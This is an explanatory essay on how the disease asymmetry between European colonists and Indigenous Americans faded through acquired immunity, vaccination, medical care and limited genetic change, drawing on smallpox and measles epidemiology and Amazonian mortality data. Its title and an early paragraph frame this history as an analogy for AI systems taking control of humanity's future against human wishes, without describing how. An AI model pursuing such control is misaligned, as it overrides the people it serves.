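# How the colonial disease advantage faded through immunity and vaccination, and what that implies for human vulnerability to AI

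## What was the colonial disease advantage, and what would it mean for it to close?

When Europeans began to settle the Americas after 1492, they brought infections that were new to the people living there, and ships carrying enslaved Africans brought more. These infections killed Indigenous people far more often than they killed colonists, and this disease asymmetry helped European powers take control of two continents. The asymmetry shrank over the following centuries as survivors became immune, some populations grew again, and people learned to protect themselves against smallpox, first by deliberately infecting people with it and later by vaccination.

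Nobody knows how many people died. In *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (1993), the geographer Linda Newson cites a middling estimate of 53.9 million inhabitants in 1492 and about 5.6 million Indigenous people in 1650, a fall of roughly 90%. Other estimates of the starting population range from 8.4 million to more than 112 million, so the percentage is uncertain. Newson attributes the decline to killing, enslavement, lost land and falling birth rates as well as epidemics, and points out that a population shrinking by only 1% a year halves in 70 years.

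Writers on AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, are interested in this history because small forces overpowered large societies that were vulnerable in a way the newcomers were not. Some treat the conquests as a precedent, while others reply that they depended too heavily on disease for the comparison to hold. Either way, the history of the Americas shows how such a vulnerability fades over a long period.

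### The diseases, and how smallpox works

The historian and physician David S. Jones, in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), lists the diseases that the Americas seem to have escaped before Columbus: smallpox, measles, influenza, bubonic plague, diphtheria, typhus, cholera, scarlet fever, whooping cough and malaria. Old skeletons show that tuberculosis was already there, along with poor nutrition in many places. But the exchange of diseases was lopsided, and livestock may be part of the reason. According to Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, the worst of the imported diseases all have reservoirs in the domestic animals of western Eurasia, whereas llamas, alpacas and guinea pigs are not known to have passed any major disease to people. Researchers have studied too few ancient remains to be sure that these American animals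 passed on none.

Smallpox, caused by the variola virus, is the disease with the fullest record and the first that people found a defense against. According to *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign, people usually catch it at close range by breathing in droplets from the mouth or throat of someone sick. They feel nothing for 10 to 14 days, then develop a fever, followed by a rash two or three days later. Patients are most infectious during the first week of the rash, when most severe cases are already in bed, so they mainly infect the people who live with them or nurse them. Smallpox therefore spread rather slowly between households, but in the studies that the chapter pools, 58% of unvaccinated family contacts fell ill.

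Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, killed about 30% of the people who caught it, according to the *Smallpox Fact Sheet* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For a single disease, epidemic mortality (the share of a whole population that dies in an outbreak) cannot exceed the case fatality rate (the share of infected people who die). Gresham College puts the toll of one epidemic at 20%, 30% or perhaps 50% of a non-immune population, and Collen and colleagues cite a smallpox outbreak among the Haida of Alaska with a death rate of 70%. If the 50% and 70% figures are right, either smallpox killed a larger share of the people it infected than it usually did elsewhere, or something besides smallpox was also killing them.

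People who recover from smallpox are immune to it for life, with very rare exceptions. The immune system is slow to produce antibodies that fit a new virus, but it responds much faster the second time, often before any symptoms appear. The body also clears the smallpox virus completely, so the disease does not return years later, as chickenpox can in the form of shingles. This protection is called acquired immunity. A person gains it during life, from infection or a medical procedure such as vaccination, and does not pass it on genetically. The vaccine's protection does not last for life, however, according to *Questions and Answers About Smallpox Disease*. Acquired immunity also covers only one disease. The National Library of Medicine's *‘Virgin-soil’ epidemics devastate Native populations* reports that people who lived through the Mexican epidemic of 1520 could no longer catch smallpox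 but had no such defense against the next imported disease.

Smallpox was endemic, meaning always present, in the large cities of early modern Europe, so most people caught it in childhood. The disease was still often fatal. Among unvaccinated patients in six Indian states in 1974 and 1975, it killed 46% of those under five, 12% of those aged 5 to 14, 21% of those aged 15 to 39 and 30% of older people. Survivors became immune, so European adults who had caught smallpox as children could safely nurse sick neighbors.

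### The virgin-soil thesis and the three things it blurs

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby named the standard explanation of the asymmetry the virgin-soil epidemic, meaning an outbreak in a population where no one living has encountered the disease before. He called such populations "immunologically almost defenseless", and everyone in them can fall ill at once. American Indian magazine's *the plague apocalypse is us* quotes Crosby's description of what follows, in which the fire goes out, nobody plants or harvests, and patients die of hunger and thirst when a little food and water would have saved them. This helps explain how an epidemic could kill more people than the virus alone would have.

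Later writers shortened this to the statement that American Indians had "no immunity". Jones objects that the phrase is literally false, since all but a few people with rare inherited disorders can mount an immune response to a new virus. It also combines three different claims: that Indigenous people had not had the diseases as children, that they lacked genes that made Europeans more resistant, and that hunger, displacement and violence under colonization had weakened them. Crosby had played down the genetic claim and stressed the other two. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), probably the best-known version of the thesis, restored the genetic claim.

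Which claim is right makes a great difference to whether the gap can close, and how fast.

The first possible cause is missing childhood exposure. The best evidence that it can do terrible damage on its own comes from Iceland, whose population was too small to keep smallpox circulating. When the virus returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a year, as Jones recounts. The dead were Europeans, and no conquest was under way. If missing exposure was also the main cause in the Americas, the gap in any one disease should close quickly. Survivors of the first epidemic are as well protected as adults in Seville, and if the disease becomes endemic, the next generation is exposed in childhood. But where people are few and scattered, the virus dies out, children grow up without exposure, and the gap opens again, as it did in Iceland. The process also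 starts over with each new disease. Neither side has much lasting immunity of this kind to influenza, which keeps changing, or to most bacterial infections.

Jones imagines Chinese ships bringing Eurasian diseases to the Americas in the 1420s, giving American populations two generations to recover before Europeans came. Their numbers might well have recovered, but most of the immune survivors would have been dead by 1492. Unless the diseases had stayed in circulation, the survivors' grandchildren would have been about as vulnerable as the survivors were before the first epidemics.

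Inherited resistance, meaning genetic differences that make a disease milder or rarer, would close a gap far more slowly. It spreads only as people without it die or have fewer children, or through intermarriage, and so takes many generations. Jones doubts that Europeans had had time to build up much of it, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, and studies of isolated Amazonian peoples found normal responses to measles and to several vaccines. The World Health Organization's chapter leans slightly the other way. It suggests, based on colonial accounts, that American Indians were more susceptible than other unvaccinated people, and it cites a mild strain that reached New Zealand in 1913 and killed 55 of 1,778 Maori patients but none of 114 Europeans. At the Maori rate, only three or four of the 114 Europeans would have died, so the contrast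 rests on very few cases, and the comparison does not allow for differences in vaccination, diet or care. The same chapter gives stronger evidence that long exposure produces only limited resistance. Smallpox still killed more than 20% of unvaccinated patients in India after some two thousand years of exposure.

If the conditions of colonization did most of the harm, the length of the gap depended on those conditions rather than on biology. The gap could narrow within a few years of people getting back food, land and peace, or it could last for as long as they went without. Jones's evidence is how widely outcomes varied. On the Peruvian coast the population fell by a factor of 58, but in the highlands by a factor of 3.4. The Navajo grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived. The Mandan of the northern Plains, whom smallpox nearly destroyed in 1837, had been short of food since the previous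 winter, and cold rain had kept them crowded indoors. People with a long history of exposure also died in large numbers when conditions were bad enough. Smallpox killed nearly 40% of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. Origins' *Early American Contagions* draws a parallel with Covid-19, which was new to everyone but still struck some communities much harder than others. Gaps in health have also continued since smallpox was eradicated. *Because its power remains naturalized* (2023) points to the earlier deaths and heavier burden of disease that Indigenous peoples still suffer across settler societies, although these peoples differ genetically.

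Conditions cannot explain all the deaths, however. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, so the first Andean epidemic struck people whom no Spaniard had yet conquered or put to work. In the Caribbean, the role of disease is less certain. Collen and colleagues report that a smallpox patient would normally have stopped being infectious before a ship finished the Atlantic crossing, which has led some scholars to blame the earliest losses there more on war and killing than on disease. Jones concludes that we probably cannot know how much each cause contributed, and allows that the common drop to a quarter of the former population could reflect either a shared biological weakness or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval. That seems right for the totals. For a place's first smallpox outbreak, though, Iceland's experience suggests that a lack of childhood exposure was enough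 to kill a third of the people. Lack of exposure does not explain a decline that lasted a century and a half, much more of which must be due to colonial rule.

### Four things that "closing" can mean

So far "the gap" has meant a difference in death rates, but people who say that the disease advantage closed may mean any of several changes.

They may mean that each outbreak killed a smaller share of the population. This can happen even if the virus remains just as dangerous to an unprotected person, because many people are immune from the last outbreak or because enough people stay well enough to fetch water and bring in the harvest.

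Saying that the advantage closed may mean that so many people were immune that outbreaks died out. This is much harder to achieve. In 1967, one crowded district of Bangladesh had vaccinated about 81% of its people but still had 119 reported cases of smallpox, according to the World Health Organization's chapter. The district had 582 people per square kilometer, so more than a hundred unprotected people remained in each square kilometer.

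A third possibility is access to a countermeasure. Before vaccination this meant variolation, deliberate infection with material from a smallpox sore to cause a milder case that left immunity. Vaccination, which here means infection with cowpox or a related virus, protected people without giving them smallpox. But the existence of a vaccine did not mean that a particular village had it. In the early 1950s, about 150 years after vaccination was introduced, there were probably still some 50 million cases of smallpox a year worldwide. In the Americas, colonial governments often decided who got the vaccine and when.

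Or they may mean that Indigenous peoples regained their numbers and their power. A people can regain its numbers without regaining power, since a population can grow for generations under somebody else's rule.

The next sections cover these meanings separately because the advantage closed at a different time in each sense, and in an order readers may not expect. Newson finds signs of recovery in Mexico's native population in the 1620s and 1630s, more than 150 years before the first vaccine.

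## How does a population become immune, and why does the protection fade?

The survivors of a smallpox epidemic were immune, but children born afterwards were not. Epidemiologists use a simple formula to calculate what share of a population must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. The birth rate largely determines how long immunity stays above that level.

### The herd immunity threshold

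The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a place where nobody is immune. As Ashby and Best explain in *Herd immunity* (2021), it depends on how many people a patient meets each day, how likely the infection is to pass at each meeting, and how long the patient stays infectious. The same virus will therefore usually have a higher R0 in a crowded village than in a scattered camp.

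When a patient meets people who are immune, those contacts cause no new infections. If S is the share of the population that is susceptible, each case produces on average R = R0 × S new cases. With an R0 of 5 and everyone susceptible, one case leads to five, and those five lead to 25. When 60% of people are immune, each case leads to two, so the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. When 80% are immune, each case leads to one, and above that share the number of cases falls. Cases stop growing when R0 × S = 1, which happens when the immune share, 1 − S, reaches 1 − 1/R0. This share is called the herd immunity threshold.

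For measles, with an R0 of roughly 12 to 18, the threshold is 92% to 94%. Smallpox spreads less easily. A news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, describes a 2001 study by Gani and Leach that put its R0 at 4 to 6, which implies a threshold of 75% to 83%. Gani and Leach attribute higher estimates, of 10 to 20, to outbreaks in which the disease spread unusually fast. They think estimates of around 2 came from overlooking people who were already immune.

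The formula assumes that people mix at random and that immune people are spread evenly through the population. But unprotected people often live near each other, so an outbreak can continue in one district after the country has passed the threshold. According to *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, smallpox outbreaks continued in India, as in the crowded district of Bangladesh, even when vaccinators had apparently reached more than 80% of the population. In 1964 a World Health Organization expert committee concluded that the eradication campaign should aim to vaccinate everyone, which proved difficult if not impossible in India.

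An epidemic also doesn't stop when it reaches the threshold. With an R0 of 5, cases peak when 80% of people have been infected, but many people are still sick then and passing the virus on. In the simplest model, 99% have caught the disease by the time it dies out. Vaccinating 80% of people beforehand would have prevented the epidemic. A population that faced smallpox without a vaccine could therefore end up far above the threshold, but only after almost everyone had caught the disease.

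### How births wear the protection down

If everyone alive at the end of such an epidemic is immune, and annual births equal 3.5% of the population, the immune share shrinks by about 3.5% a year. After t years, the susceptible share is 1 − e^(−0.035t), which is the share of people born since the epidemic.

If the virus comes back, a second formula gives the share of the population, z, that catches it: z = S × (1 − e^(−R0 × z)). The term e^(−R0 × z) is a susceptible person's chance of avoiding infection during the epidemic. The table applies both formulas to a disease with an R0 of 5 that kills 30% of the people who catch it, about the fatality rate of severe smallpox.

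| Years since the last epidemic | Share susceptible | New cases per case | Share infected if the virus returns | Share of population killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 | no epidemic | close to 0 |
| 6.4 | 20% | 1.0 | no epidemic | close to 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.5 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 2.5 | 45% | 14% |
| 30 | 65% | 3.3 | 62% | 19% |
| 56 | 86% | 4.3 | 85% | 25% |

Herd immunity lasts a little over six years. After ten years an epidemic is possible, but only children under ten can catch the disease, and their parents are well enough to nurse them. The last row covers the interval between the smallpox epidemics of 1781 and 1837 on the northern Plains. If nothing had intervened, about 86% of people would have been susceptible by 1837, nearly as large a share as in a population never exposed to the disease. An epidemic after 56 years kills five times as large a share of the population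 as one after ten years.

"If nothing had intervened" means that the virus stays away for the whole period, nobody gets vaccinated, and nobody moves in or out. The calculation also assumes that immunity lasts for life and that immune people die at the same rate as everyone else. A smaller outbreak or a vaccination campaign during the period would lower the 86%. The population does not have to stay the same size, because newborns dilute the immune share at the same rate in a growing population.

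The 3.5% figure is an illustration, but it is realistic for a population with many children. *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966) gives the number of children added each year to 19 island populations, after subtracting infant deaths. This was 3.6% to 3.9% of the population in Fiji, Samoa and Tonga, but only 2.2% in the Faroe Islands. At the Faroese rate, herd immunity would last about ten years instead of six. With the original birth rate and an R0 of 8, it would last less than four. So the protection left by a smallpox epidemic is unlikely to last much more than a decade unless the virus keeps coming back or people keep vaccinating.

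Measles in the Faroes also provides a real test of the formula. The disease reached the islands in 1846, for the first time in 65 years. Falk Library's *A natural experiment* reports that about 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants caught it, or 77%. At 2.2% a year, the formula predicts that 76% of the inhabitants would have been susceptible. The match is partly luck, because 2.2% is a rate from the 1950s and some susceptible people probably escaped infection, but the formula was not far off after 65 years.

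The Danish physician Peter Panum investigated that epidemic and interviewed old people who had caught measles in the previous one. None of them caught it again, according to Hektoen International (2021), so their immunity had lasted 65 years with no further exposure. The survivors of 1781 had also learned that isolating a house or a village could keep measles out, and they could pass on this knowledge but not their immunity.

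Vaccination programs have to keep up with births too. Ashby and Best put the threshold for measles in the United Kingdom at 93%, and vaccination coverage reached that level in 1992. For the next ten years the country never had more than 500 cases a year, compared with at least 200,000 a year before the vaccine. Then false claims that the vaccine was linked to autism frightened parents, and coverage fell to 80% by 2004. Measles outbreaks returned, and in 2018 the country lost its official measles elimination status.

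### Why small groups lost their immunity again and again

In a large city, the disease is always present, so it infects new children before many uninfected ones build up. A small community goes for long periods without any cases. The statistician Maurice Bartlett worked out this pattern in 1957 from measles records for 19 towns in England and Wales. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) summarizes his result.

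Bartlett described three types of place. In cities of more than about 250,000 people (Type I), measles was always present, with a larger outbreak now and then. In towns of roughly 10,000 to 250,000 people (Type II), epidemics came at fairly regular intervals and the disease disappeared between them. Smaller places (Type III) had measles only when someone brought it in. It then spread quickly, ran out of people to infect and died out.

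Measles needs a population of a quarter of a million to keep circulating because it has no animal host and people who recover no longer carry it. Cases come in bursts that use up most of the susceptible people at once, so the virus needs thousands of new children a year. Black calculates that if cases came one after another, 30 new susceptible people a year would be enough.

Black tested Bartlett's figure on islands, where new infections arrive less often than in an English town. Measles died out at some point on every island with fewer than 500,000 people. Fiji, with 346,000, reported cases in 64% of months, and Tonga, with 57,000, in 12%. Only Hawaii, with 550,000, had cases in every month, and even there travelers may have been bringing the virus back. Epidemics ended sooner where people lived close together, so Black thought that measles might persist in a more scattered population of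 as few as 200,000. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007) finds that a high birth rate also lowers the number of people measles needs to persist. Chickenpox can persist among fewer than 1,000 people because the virus can lie dormant in the body for years.

Most of the Amazonian peoples whom Walker and colleagues studied were far below these numbers. The median epidemic in their collection struck a group of 180 people. In groups that small, outbreaks of a disease were often so far apart that all or most survivors of one had died of old age before the next. When the disease came back, hardly anyone was immune, and the group in effect went through another virgin-soil epidemic. An infection could reach these groups through a chain of neighboring peoples, even if they never met outsiders. But most outbreaks stayed within one society, leaving its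 neighbors as susceptible as before.

An isolated community's growing vulnerability to a disease is fairly easy to calculate, even when nobody can predict when the disease will return. *Predictability in a highly stochastic system* (Caudron, Mahmud and colleagues, 2015) used measles records from 1901 to 1965 for the Danish island of Bornholm, the Faroes and four districts of Iceland. Its model keeps a running count of susceptible people, adding births and subtracting infections about every two weeks. Once an outbreak had started, the model could predict its final size reasonably well. The predictions were best for the Icelandic district of Hafnarfjörður, where they accounted for 88% of the variation in epidemic size. The date of the next outbreak depended on when an infected person happened to arrive. Each year without measles left more people susceptible, which made the next epidemic larger.

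### How disease became a regular visitor in the Petit Nord

A small population can escape this cycle without growing to a quarter of a million if it has enough contact with places where the disease is always present. Paul Hackett's history of the Petit Nord, the country between Lake Superior and Lake Winnipeg, traces this change from 1670 to 1846. A review of the book, *Paul Hackett, A Very Remarkable Sickness* (Burton, 2003), explains Hackett's terms. A "near population" has regular contact with a city or some other pool of endemic disease, and suffers frequent, mild epidemics, mostly among children. A "peripheral population" is too far away for regular contact, so its epidemics are rarer and more severe, and adults fall ill along with the children.

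For most of this period the Petit Nord was peripheral. The Hudson's Bay Company began trading there in 1670, and infections spread among the people who came to its posts to trade furs. The region's first documented smallpox outbreak was at York Factory in 1720. The next was in 1737, from an epidemic that had begun in Boston almost a decade earlier and traveled through Albany and Montreal. This outbreak reached only the western and southwestern edges of the region, so people elsewhere gained no new immunity. Then, between 1779 and 1783, one of the worst smallpox epidemics in the continent's history spread from Mexico as far north as Great Slave Lake. It killed a large part of many bands but missed others entirely.

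Competition between fur companies then brought more trading posts and travel, and cities in the northeastern United States had grown large enough for diseases to circulate permanently. Even so, the Petit Nord stayed fairly isolated until about 1820, partly because settlers were heading south along the Ohio River instead. Hackett dates the change to 1821, after which epidemics arrived much more often and mumps and chickenpox appeared for the first time.

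In the long run this should have made each disease milder, because people would have caught it as children. But the transition was deadly. Epidemics now came so close together that they overlapped, and people still weak from one infection died of another they would normally have survived. In 1846 influenza, measles and dysentery all struck, and a vast number of people died. The model behind the table doesn't account for overlapping epidemics, because it covers one disease at a time.

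Unlike the other diseases, smallpox did not become more frequent after 1821, which Hackett credits to the Hudson's Bay Company's vaccination program. People in the Petit Nord thus became immune to measles mainly by catching it, while many became immune to smallpox without ever having it. But the protection from vaccination lasted only as long as someone kept supplying the vaccine.

### Did descendants inherit resistance?

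If the survivors of the early epidemics had genetic resistance as well as acquired immunity, their descendants would have kept some protection even after decades without the disease. The gap in vulnerability between Indigenous people and Europeans would then have narrowed permanently.

Like Iceland's smallpox epidemic of 1707, measles epidemics among isolated Europeans suggest that people were vulnerable because they had not been exposed in childhood, rather than because of their ancestry. *Age-specific measles mortality during the late 19th–early 20th centuries* (Shanks, Waller and colleagues, 2015) shows that measles killed adults as well as children in Iceland in 1846, when even many of the oldest inhabitants had never had it. In the First World War, measles killed more than 10% of the Scottish soldiers from isolated Highland areas who caught it in recruit camps, while most of their comrades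 from the cities had already had it as children.

Shanks and colleagues add that on Pacific islands, where a first measles epidemic could kill up to a fifth of the people, later epidemics quickly became less deadly. This happened too fast for genetic change to explain it. The researchers suspect that contact with the outside world gradually made islanders immune to other respiratory infections, so fewer measles patients died of pneumonia. More adults also stayed healthy in later epidemics and could look after the sick.

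None of this rules out a smaller genetic effect. Walker and colleagues describe one way this could work. Indigenous Americans, and Amazonians especially, descend from a series of small founding groups, so they have less genetic variety than most populations. A virus that does well in one person may then do well in the next, because their immune systems are alike. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly correlation. For a few infections elsewhere, biologists know exactly how a gene protects people. One variant common in Europe removes part of a receptor that HIV uses to enter cells, and some variants of the Duffy blood group keep out one of the malaria parasites. Researchers have found nothing as clear to explain the toll of measles or smallpox in the Americas. The closest is suggestive evidence that some gene variants common among the Aché of Paraguay make people more susceptible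 to tuberculosis.

Ancient DNA allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare people who lived before the epidemics with people living now. Collen and colleagues review two such studies. In the first, researchers compared the protein-coding DNA of 50 ancient and modern First Nations people from Canada. They found that several variants of an immune gene called HLA-DQA1 had once been nearly universal, which suggests they were useful. HLA genes code for molecules that display fragments of microbes on the surface of a cell, where immune cells can recognize them. Most of these variants had since become much rarer. One explanation is that they protected people against American diseases and lost their value when European ones arrived. But when the researchers used other methods to look for signs of selection in modern Tsimshian people, they could not reproduce the result. In the second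 study, researchers used the genomes of seven ancient individuals from the Andes and identified a handful of immune genes that may have changed in highlanders after contact, though chance could also explain those changes.

Chance can make the effects of natural selection hard to detect. About 20 generations have passed since 1492. Suppose that 5% of the copies of some gene were initially a protective variant, and that in each generation this variant left 15% more copies than the alternative. That is very strong selection, though some studies of Latin American populations have inferred it. The variant would now stand at about 46%, which a geneticist could hardly miss. With a 2% advantage, it would have reached only about 7%. But in a small population, gene frequencies also change substantially depending on which people happen to have children, a process called genetic drift. If only 100 people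 had children in each generation, drift alone could easily carry the variant from 5% to 12% over the same period, or eliminate it. According to one estimate that Collen and colleagues cite, the Indigenous ancestors of today's Puerto Ricans fell below an effective population of 100, which roughly means the number who passed on their genes. The epidemics should have favored resistant people, but by shrinking populations they also made the evidence of that selection very hard to interpret.

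Resistance could also have arrived through intermarriage, which is faster than waiting for a rare variant to spread. Collen and colleagues describe a study of Mexicans of mixed ancestry that found 47 stretches of DNA that natural selection may have favored, many related to immunity. In 29 of these, the favored version came from outside the Americas. This is probably the best genetic evidence that inheritance closed some of the gap, but it applies to people with European, African or Asian ancestors as well as Indigenous ones, and it does not identify the diseases responsible.

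Death records show how much is left for genes to explain. *Population-level differences in disease transmission* (Elderd, Dwyer and Dukic, 2013) fitted an epidemic model to monthly deaths in 13 smallpox outbreaks. Eight took place between 1780 and 1782 in Native American mission communities in what are now Mexico and the southwestern United States, where smallpox was apparently new. The other five were in Boston, three English towns and Mauritius, among people of European and African descent whose communities had met it before. The virus spread about equally well in both groups. The estimated R0 was 8.1 (4.1 to 15.5) for the missions and 6.7 (3.2 to 14.4) for the others, and these margins of error are too wide for the difference to mean much. The estimated case fatality rates were 39% for the missions and 12% for the others. Some of that difference may come from the records, since the mission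 figures count deaths from any cause during the outbreak and the others count only smallpox deaths.

Their figures also let us separate the effect of acquired immunity from other factors. In the English town of Chester, smallpox killed 202 of 12,009 people in 1774, or 1.7%. Only about 3,060 residents were susceptible, so it killed 6.6% of the people it could infect. Immunity from earlier outbreaks had cut the town's death toll to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. In five missions in New Mexico, where the model treats everyone as susceptible, 23% to 47% of the population died, which is still three to seven times the rate among Chester's susceptible people.

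Elderd and colleagues cannot say how much of the remaining difference came from genes and how much from food, water or the way people lived. The five missions were close together, and smallpox reached all of them within a few months. It killed 62 of 270 people at Pojoaque and 272 of 578 at Santo Domingo. Different peoples lived at different missions, so genes could have played some part, but a twofold difference in death rates between neighboring communities in the same epidemic is hard to attribute to a weakness that all Native Americans shared.

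## How quickly did epidemics become less deadly after contact?

The mission records from New Mexico cover a single smallpox epidemic, so they can't show whether the next one killed fewer people. That requires death counts from successive epidemics over the decades after first contact. The fullest such record comes from the Amazon, where some societies had no lasting contact with outsiders until the 1980s.

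### Two half-lives from the Amazon

Walker and colleagues collected reports of 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies in Greater Amazonia between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Much of the material came from the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian organization whose website has an entry on every Indigenous society in the country. The rest came from ethnographies.

A typical report states that 32 of 180 people died of measles in 1965. The researchers used such figures to calculate annual death rates from epidemics. They usually assumed an epidemic lasted one year. When a report covered several years of deaths, they divided by the number of years. They dated contact from the first sustained peaceful dealings with outsiders, so earlier raids and brief encounters don't count.

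The median epidemic killed 18% of the group and the average epidemic killed 25%, but death rates ranged from 0.2% to 97%. Measles accounts for 37% of the records, influenza for 25% and malaria for 13%. Each killed about a quarter of the population on average.

Mortality fell as the years since contact went by. The curve that fits best is

y = 0.26e^(−0.036x)

where x is the number of years since contact and y is the share of the population that dies in a year of epidemic. At contact the curve gives 26%, and it falls by about 3.5% of its current value each year. Its half-life, the time mortality takes to halve, is the value of x at which e^(−0.036x) equals ½. That is ln 2 ÷ 0.036, or 0.693 ÷ 0.036, which comes to about 19 years.

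Only the Kayapó of Brazil had enough recorded epidemics (11) to fit a separate curve, y = 0.77e^(−0.123x). It gives a half-life for epidemic mortality of 0.693 ÷ 0.123, or about 5.6 years.

| Years since contact | Mortality, all 59 societies | Mortality, Kayapó |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 22% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 23% |
| 20 | 13% | 7% |
| 30 | 9% | 2% |

Mortality among the Kayapó started far above the general curve and fell below it after about 12 years. Epidemics came about seven years apart on average and became less frequent as time since contact increased, so deaths per decade fell faster than the table suggests.

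### How far to trust the 19 years

In the main curve, time since contact accounts for only 19% of the variation in mortality (R² = 0.19), so on its own it predicts very little about how deadly a group's next epidemic will be. The Kayapó curve fits much better (R² = 0.62), but it is based on 11 epidemics in subgroups that made contact at different times.

Mortality also depended on the calendar year. A people contacted in 1970 could get antibiotics and vaccines that did not exist in 1900. When Walker and colleagues included both time since contact and calendar year in one model, mortality fell by about 3.1% for each year since contact and by a further 1.6% for each calendar year. The first effect alone would halve mortality in 22 years. But each year after contact is also a later calendar year, so a society's mortality would fall by about 4.7% a year and halve in roughly 15 years.

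The calendar effect also lowers the model's estimate of mortality at first contact, from 24% for a group contacted in 1963 to 10% for one contacted in 2015. The second group would have no more experience of measles than the first, so acquired immunity cannot explain the drop. But the 2015 figure is an extrapolation, because the latest contact in the data was in 1987. Only four of the epidemics happened after 2000. Each killed less than 5% of the population, but two were hepatitis outbreaks, probably of a type that rarely kills.

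Better records may account for some of the apparent progress. An outbreak that killed two people probably left no trace in 1895 but could easily have made the news in 1995, so the early data may overrepresent severe outbreaks. There is also little data for the later years of the curve, since half the epidemics struck within eight years of contact and none came more than 88 years after it.

Groups that died out soon after contact had no later epidemics to report, so the curve for later decades describes only survivors. If the surviving groups had been healthier or better cared for all along, mortality would appear to fall with time even if no single group had improved. The combined model partly addresses this by allowing for lasting differences between societies, but it cannot estimate them very precisely from an average of two epidemics per society. Walker and colleagues also had to leave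 out several missionary contacts that killed many people, including those with the Zuruahã in 1978 and the Zo'é in 1982, because nobody had documented them well enough.

Many people had already died before the count began at sustained peaceful contact. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) reports that Brazil's Indigenous populations in the 20th century were on average more than five times larger before sustained peaceful contact than at the time of contact. Violence, displacement and disease caused this loss of over 80%.

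The 19-year half-life is therefore a rough figure for groups that had survived the worst. The evidence supports a decline in deadliness over decades rather than centuries, but it doesn't establish a rate that would apply to another continent or disease. After one half-life, an epidemic still killed 13% of the population.

### Immunity or medical care?

As the years pass after contact, more people have had measles and more live within reach of a clinic. Walker and colleagues could not separate the effect of past infection from that of medical care, because ethnographers seldom recorded what care people received and almost never took blood samples. Visitors also became more likely to be vaccinated, so they brought in fewer infections. Medicine may not have been the whole cause of the decline in mortality. If it had been, mortality should have fallen more steeply after recent contacts than after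 early ones, and the researchers found no such difference.

Kim Hill, one of the researchers, reached several groups within weeks of their first peaceful contact. Among the Yora of Peru, foreign missionaries provided excellent care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. Much the same happened in an Ache community in Paraguay in 1975, when Catholic missionaries took a vacation after a year of providing care. The care had evidently been keeping people alive, and six months or a year of contact had not made either group safe without it.

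Other Ache groups fared better. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics whenever a respiratory infection turned into pneumonia. One person died. A missionary family contacted the 35 people of Puerto Barra in 1979 and stayed, and nobody died from the contact. At the main curve's starting death rate of 26%, a single epidemic would have killed about 16 of these 60 people. The curve takes 76 years to fall to one death in 60. The groups are small, and the person describing them helped with such contacts, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

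Well-meant contact could still be deadly without medical care. *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)* (Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a measles epidemic from the accounts of survivors and their children. Around 1962, a rancher whom the Hitnü remember as a good man persuaded about 300 of them to leave their scattered forest settlements for a village he built beside his ranch. Measles arrived two years later and killed at least 100 people. The survivors burned the village and returned to the forest. Nobody registered the deaths, so the total depends on what relatives, settlers and doctors remembered. By 1982 measles had still not returned, so the group's immunity was probably lapsing.

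*Fifty years of primary health care in the rainforest* (Eersel, Vreden and colleagues, 2018) covers the longest trial of continuous care, in southern Suriname. In the 1960s the Trio, Wayana and Akurio moved into larger villages near new airstrips, where infections spread faster. An organization called Medical Mission opened free clinics there and staffed them with local people. Use was heavy at first, averaging 28 visits per person a year in 1968–70. The death rate fell from 15.9 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–67 to 4.9 in 1973–77, and has stayed near that level. Without a comparison group, we can't say how much of the fall came from the clinics and how much from growing immunity. But it took about ten years, and most of the people who benefited had lived through the outbreaks of the 1960s.

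Malaria cases there rose almost tenfold while the population became much safer from coughs and fevers in general. They went from 54 per 1,000 people a year in 1968–70 to 518 in 2003–05, then fell to about two in 2012–14. Eersel and colleagues blame the surge partly on the civil war of 1986 to 1992, which also wrecked the health service in the interior.

This evidence has fed a dispute over the remaining isolated peoples. Brazil, Colombia and Peru generally leave them alone because they believe contact would endanger them more than isolation does. Walker, Kesler and Hill used satellite images to track eight such groups' gardens and found only one group that was both large and growing. They recommend contacting the groups that are not growing, provided that doctors come along and stay for years. When about 40 Txapanawa made contact in Brazil in 2014, the government reported no deaths, despite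 early reports of respiratory infections. The recommendation depends on a government continuing to pay for doctors in a remote forest long after the first meeting, and the Yora's experience shows the danger of doctors leaving early.

### Influenza in 1918

A people long past first contact could still suffer losses as heavy as those in the Amazon. Missionaries had lived in Samoa since the 1830s, and the Amazonian curve would predict mortality of 1% to 2% some 80 years after contact. But in 1918 influenza killed 19% to 22% of the people of Western Samoa, the worst rate of any country or territory in that pandemic, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008). New Zealand lost 0.7% of its people. In Western Samoa, food ran short and there was little medical help.

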